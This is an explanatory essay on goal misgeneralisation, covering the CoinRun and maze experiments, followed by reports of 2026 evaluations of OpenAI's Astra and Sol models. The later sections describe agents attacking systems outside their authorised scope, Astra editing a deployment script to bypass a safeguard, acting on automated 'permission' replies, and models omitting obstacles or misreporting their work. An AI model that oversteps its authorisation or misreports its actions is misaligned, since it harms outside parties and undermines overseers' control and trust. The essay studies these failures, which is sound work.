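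Brian Cantwell Smith thinks AI systems lack judgment because they have no stake in what happens. A living creature has a stake because it may die if it misunderstands the world. Schrier's 2021 review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, illustrates Smith's point with a cat. A program can label a picture as a cat. A person might refuse to apply the label if it would put the animal on the dinner menu, while also caring that her refusal could offend her host or leave people hungry. Smith says the programs don't "give a damn", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher John Haugeland, and argues that more data and computing power won't change this.

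This argument applies to every approach to AI that existed or that researchers were planning in 2019, not just to narrow training. But it doesn't apply to all computation, and Smith accepts that an artificial system could in principle be genuinely intelligent.

Schrier wrote that no existing algorithm could balk at an impossible input or express moral outrage. Language models now commonly do both, at least in words. Smith could reply that the outcome still means nothing to the model, and it is hard to see what behaviour could refute that. But researchers can test whether a system acts in line with the purpose of its task without settling whether the task means anything to it.

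### When the coin moves

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes such a test in CoinRun, the game that Cobbe and colleagues had used to test agents on new levels. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. It was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

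Unlike the scheduler, the CoinRun agent had the right reward. But getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same points in every training level, so the reward did not favor the first goal over the second. In levels where the two goals differed, the agent scored badly on its own reward, which the scheduler had not done.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, so the number of coins collected can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

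A little variety in training helped a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more often if it was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze, where an agent had learned to go to the top right corner instead of to a piece of cheese. The agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area in training. But developers can add the right variety only if they have thought of the goals that the agent might confuse.

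Sometimes training doesn't determine which goal is correct. In one experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This was a failure if the developers wanted it to reach lines, but the training hadn't established whether colour or shape mattered.

Another agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still made detours to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed which keys it was carrying.

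Saying that these agents pursue a goal is partly an interpretation. The CoinRun agent might have been running to the wall at the end of the level instead of just running right. The researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent kept going all 114 times it reached it. But the critic, a part of the network that estimates how good each state is, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The critic and the part of the network that chose the agent's moves had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

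### Going beyond the authorised target

The CoinRun agent's only information about the purpose of its task was the reward. A language model can also learn about purposes from its training text and its instructions. It could probably explain why a scanning schedule should take account of surgery, but it might not act on this knowledge during a long task.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that was not part of their task. OpenAI then built an evaluation to see whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was very hard or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch announcement, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

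OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took some of the hardest problems from an existing security test and put a second copy of the answer in a system outside the assigned target. At maximum reasoning effort, the model Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4 per cent of the time. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 per cent of the problems legitimately. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

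This is some evidence that restraint can transfer. OpenAI says it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks but built none to match this evaluation. It also warns that the result covers only two planted systems in unusually difficult problems. Astra's written reasoning often included the possibility that the problem was impossible on purpose, so it may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company revised several other published scores after the launch.

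The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a much less reassuring result when it put Astra in simulated security challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions didn't say whether internet use was allowed, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Astra was more likely than Sol to make such attacks in AISI's tests. OpenAI's evaluation would suggest the reverse.

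The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, had similar trouble. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Mint adds that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

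OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

### Misunderstanding a limit or ignoring it

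An agent that oversteps may have misunderstood the situation, or it may have understood but not acted on that understanding. AISI examined a subset of runs in which Astra seemed especially likely to overstep. Astra's reasoning considered the scope of the task in all of these runs, but it still often attacked targets outside that scope. It often asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, sometimes even after its reasoning had recognised them as automated.

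Astra also appears to have knowingly overridden a limit in OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work. A user asked it to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed version of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. Astra must have understood the safeguard to make this exception, though it may have believed the user's request took priority. Such cases were rare. Serious flags of any kind came up in 34 of 54,218 simulated tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol.

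Other results look more like misunderstanding. Astra almost stopped attacking outside targets when AISI stated the limit clearly, which suggests that it had been unsure of the limit before. A person hired to test the locks of one building would know without being told that the building next door was off limits. In simulated office work, Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 18.8 per cent of tests, and in 8.0 per cent when it was given a written policy on when to ask for approval. OpenAI blames such behaviour in coding mostly on eagerness to finish the task and on treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

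However, an instruction can help even when the learner already has the relevant knowledge. Gick and Holyoak's students remembered the story about the general but mostly didn't use it until they were given a hint. A clear rule could likewise make a model use what it has already learned about authorisation.

In its reasoning, Astra also often considered whether the environment was simulated, sometimes reaching the right conclusion. If it attacked only targets it rightly believed were fake, AISI's result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real systems. But AISI notes that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going out of scope in real incidents. Those models may have known that attacking real companies was wrong and still misunderstood where they were.

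Researchers could separate the two kinds of failure by describing each action to the same model in a new conversation and asking whether it was authorised. If the model usually answers no for actions it has taken, the problem is mainly guidance; if it answers yes, it has misunderstood the limits. The new conversation must include everything the agent had seen, because a short description could make the limit more obvious than it was during the task.

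A model that fully understands authorisation could still fail to be guided by it if the training reward leaves authorisation out. Suppose training gives 1 point for each solved problem. Honest work succeeds 1.3 per cent of the time, as Astra's did on the hardest problems, and an unauthorised shortcut succeeds half the time (an invented figure). The shortcut then earns 0.5 points on average and honest work earns 0.013. If developers catch one shortcut in five, the penalty must be more than about 2.4 points for honest work to score higher on average.

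The language model has the same problem as the scheduler, except that it may be able to describe what the reward omits. OpenAI does penalise unauthorised actions in training, and the restraint Astra learned from this seems to have held in OpenAI's own evaluation but not reliably in AISI's.
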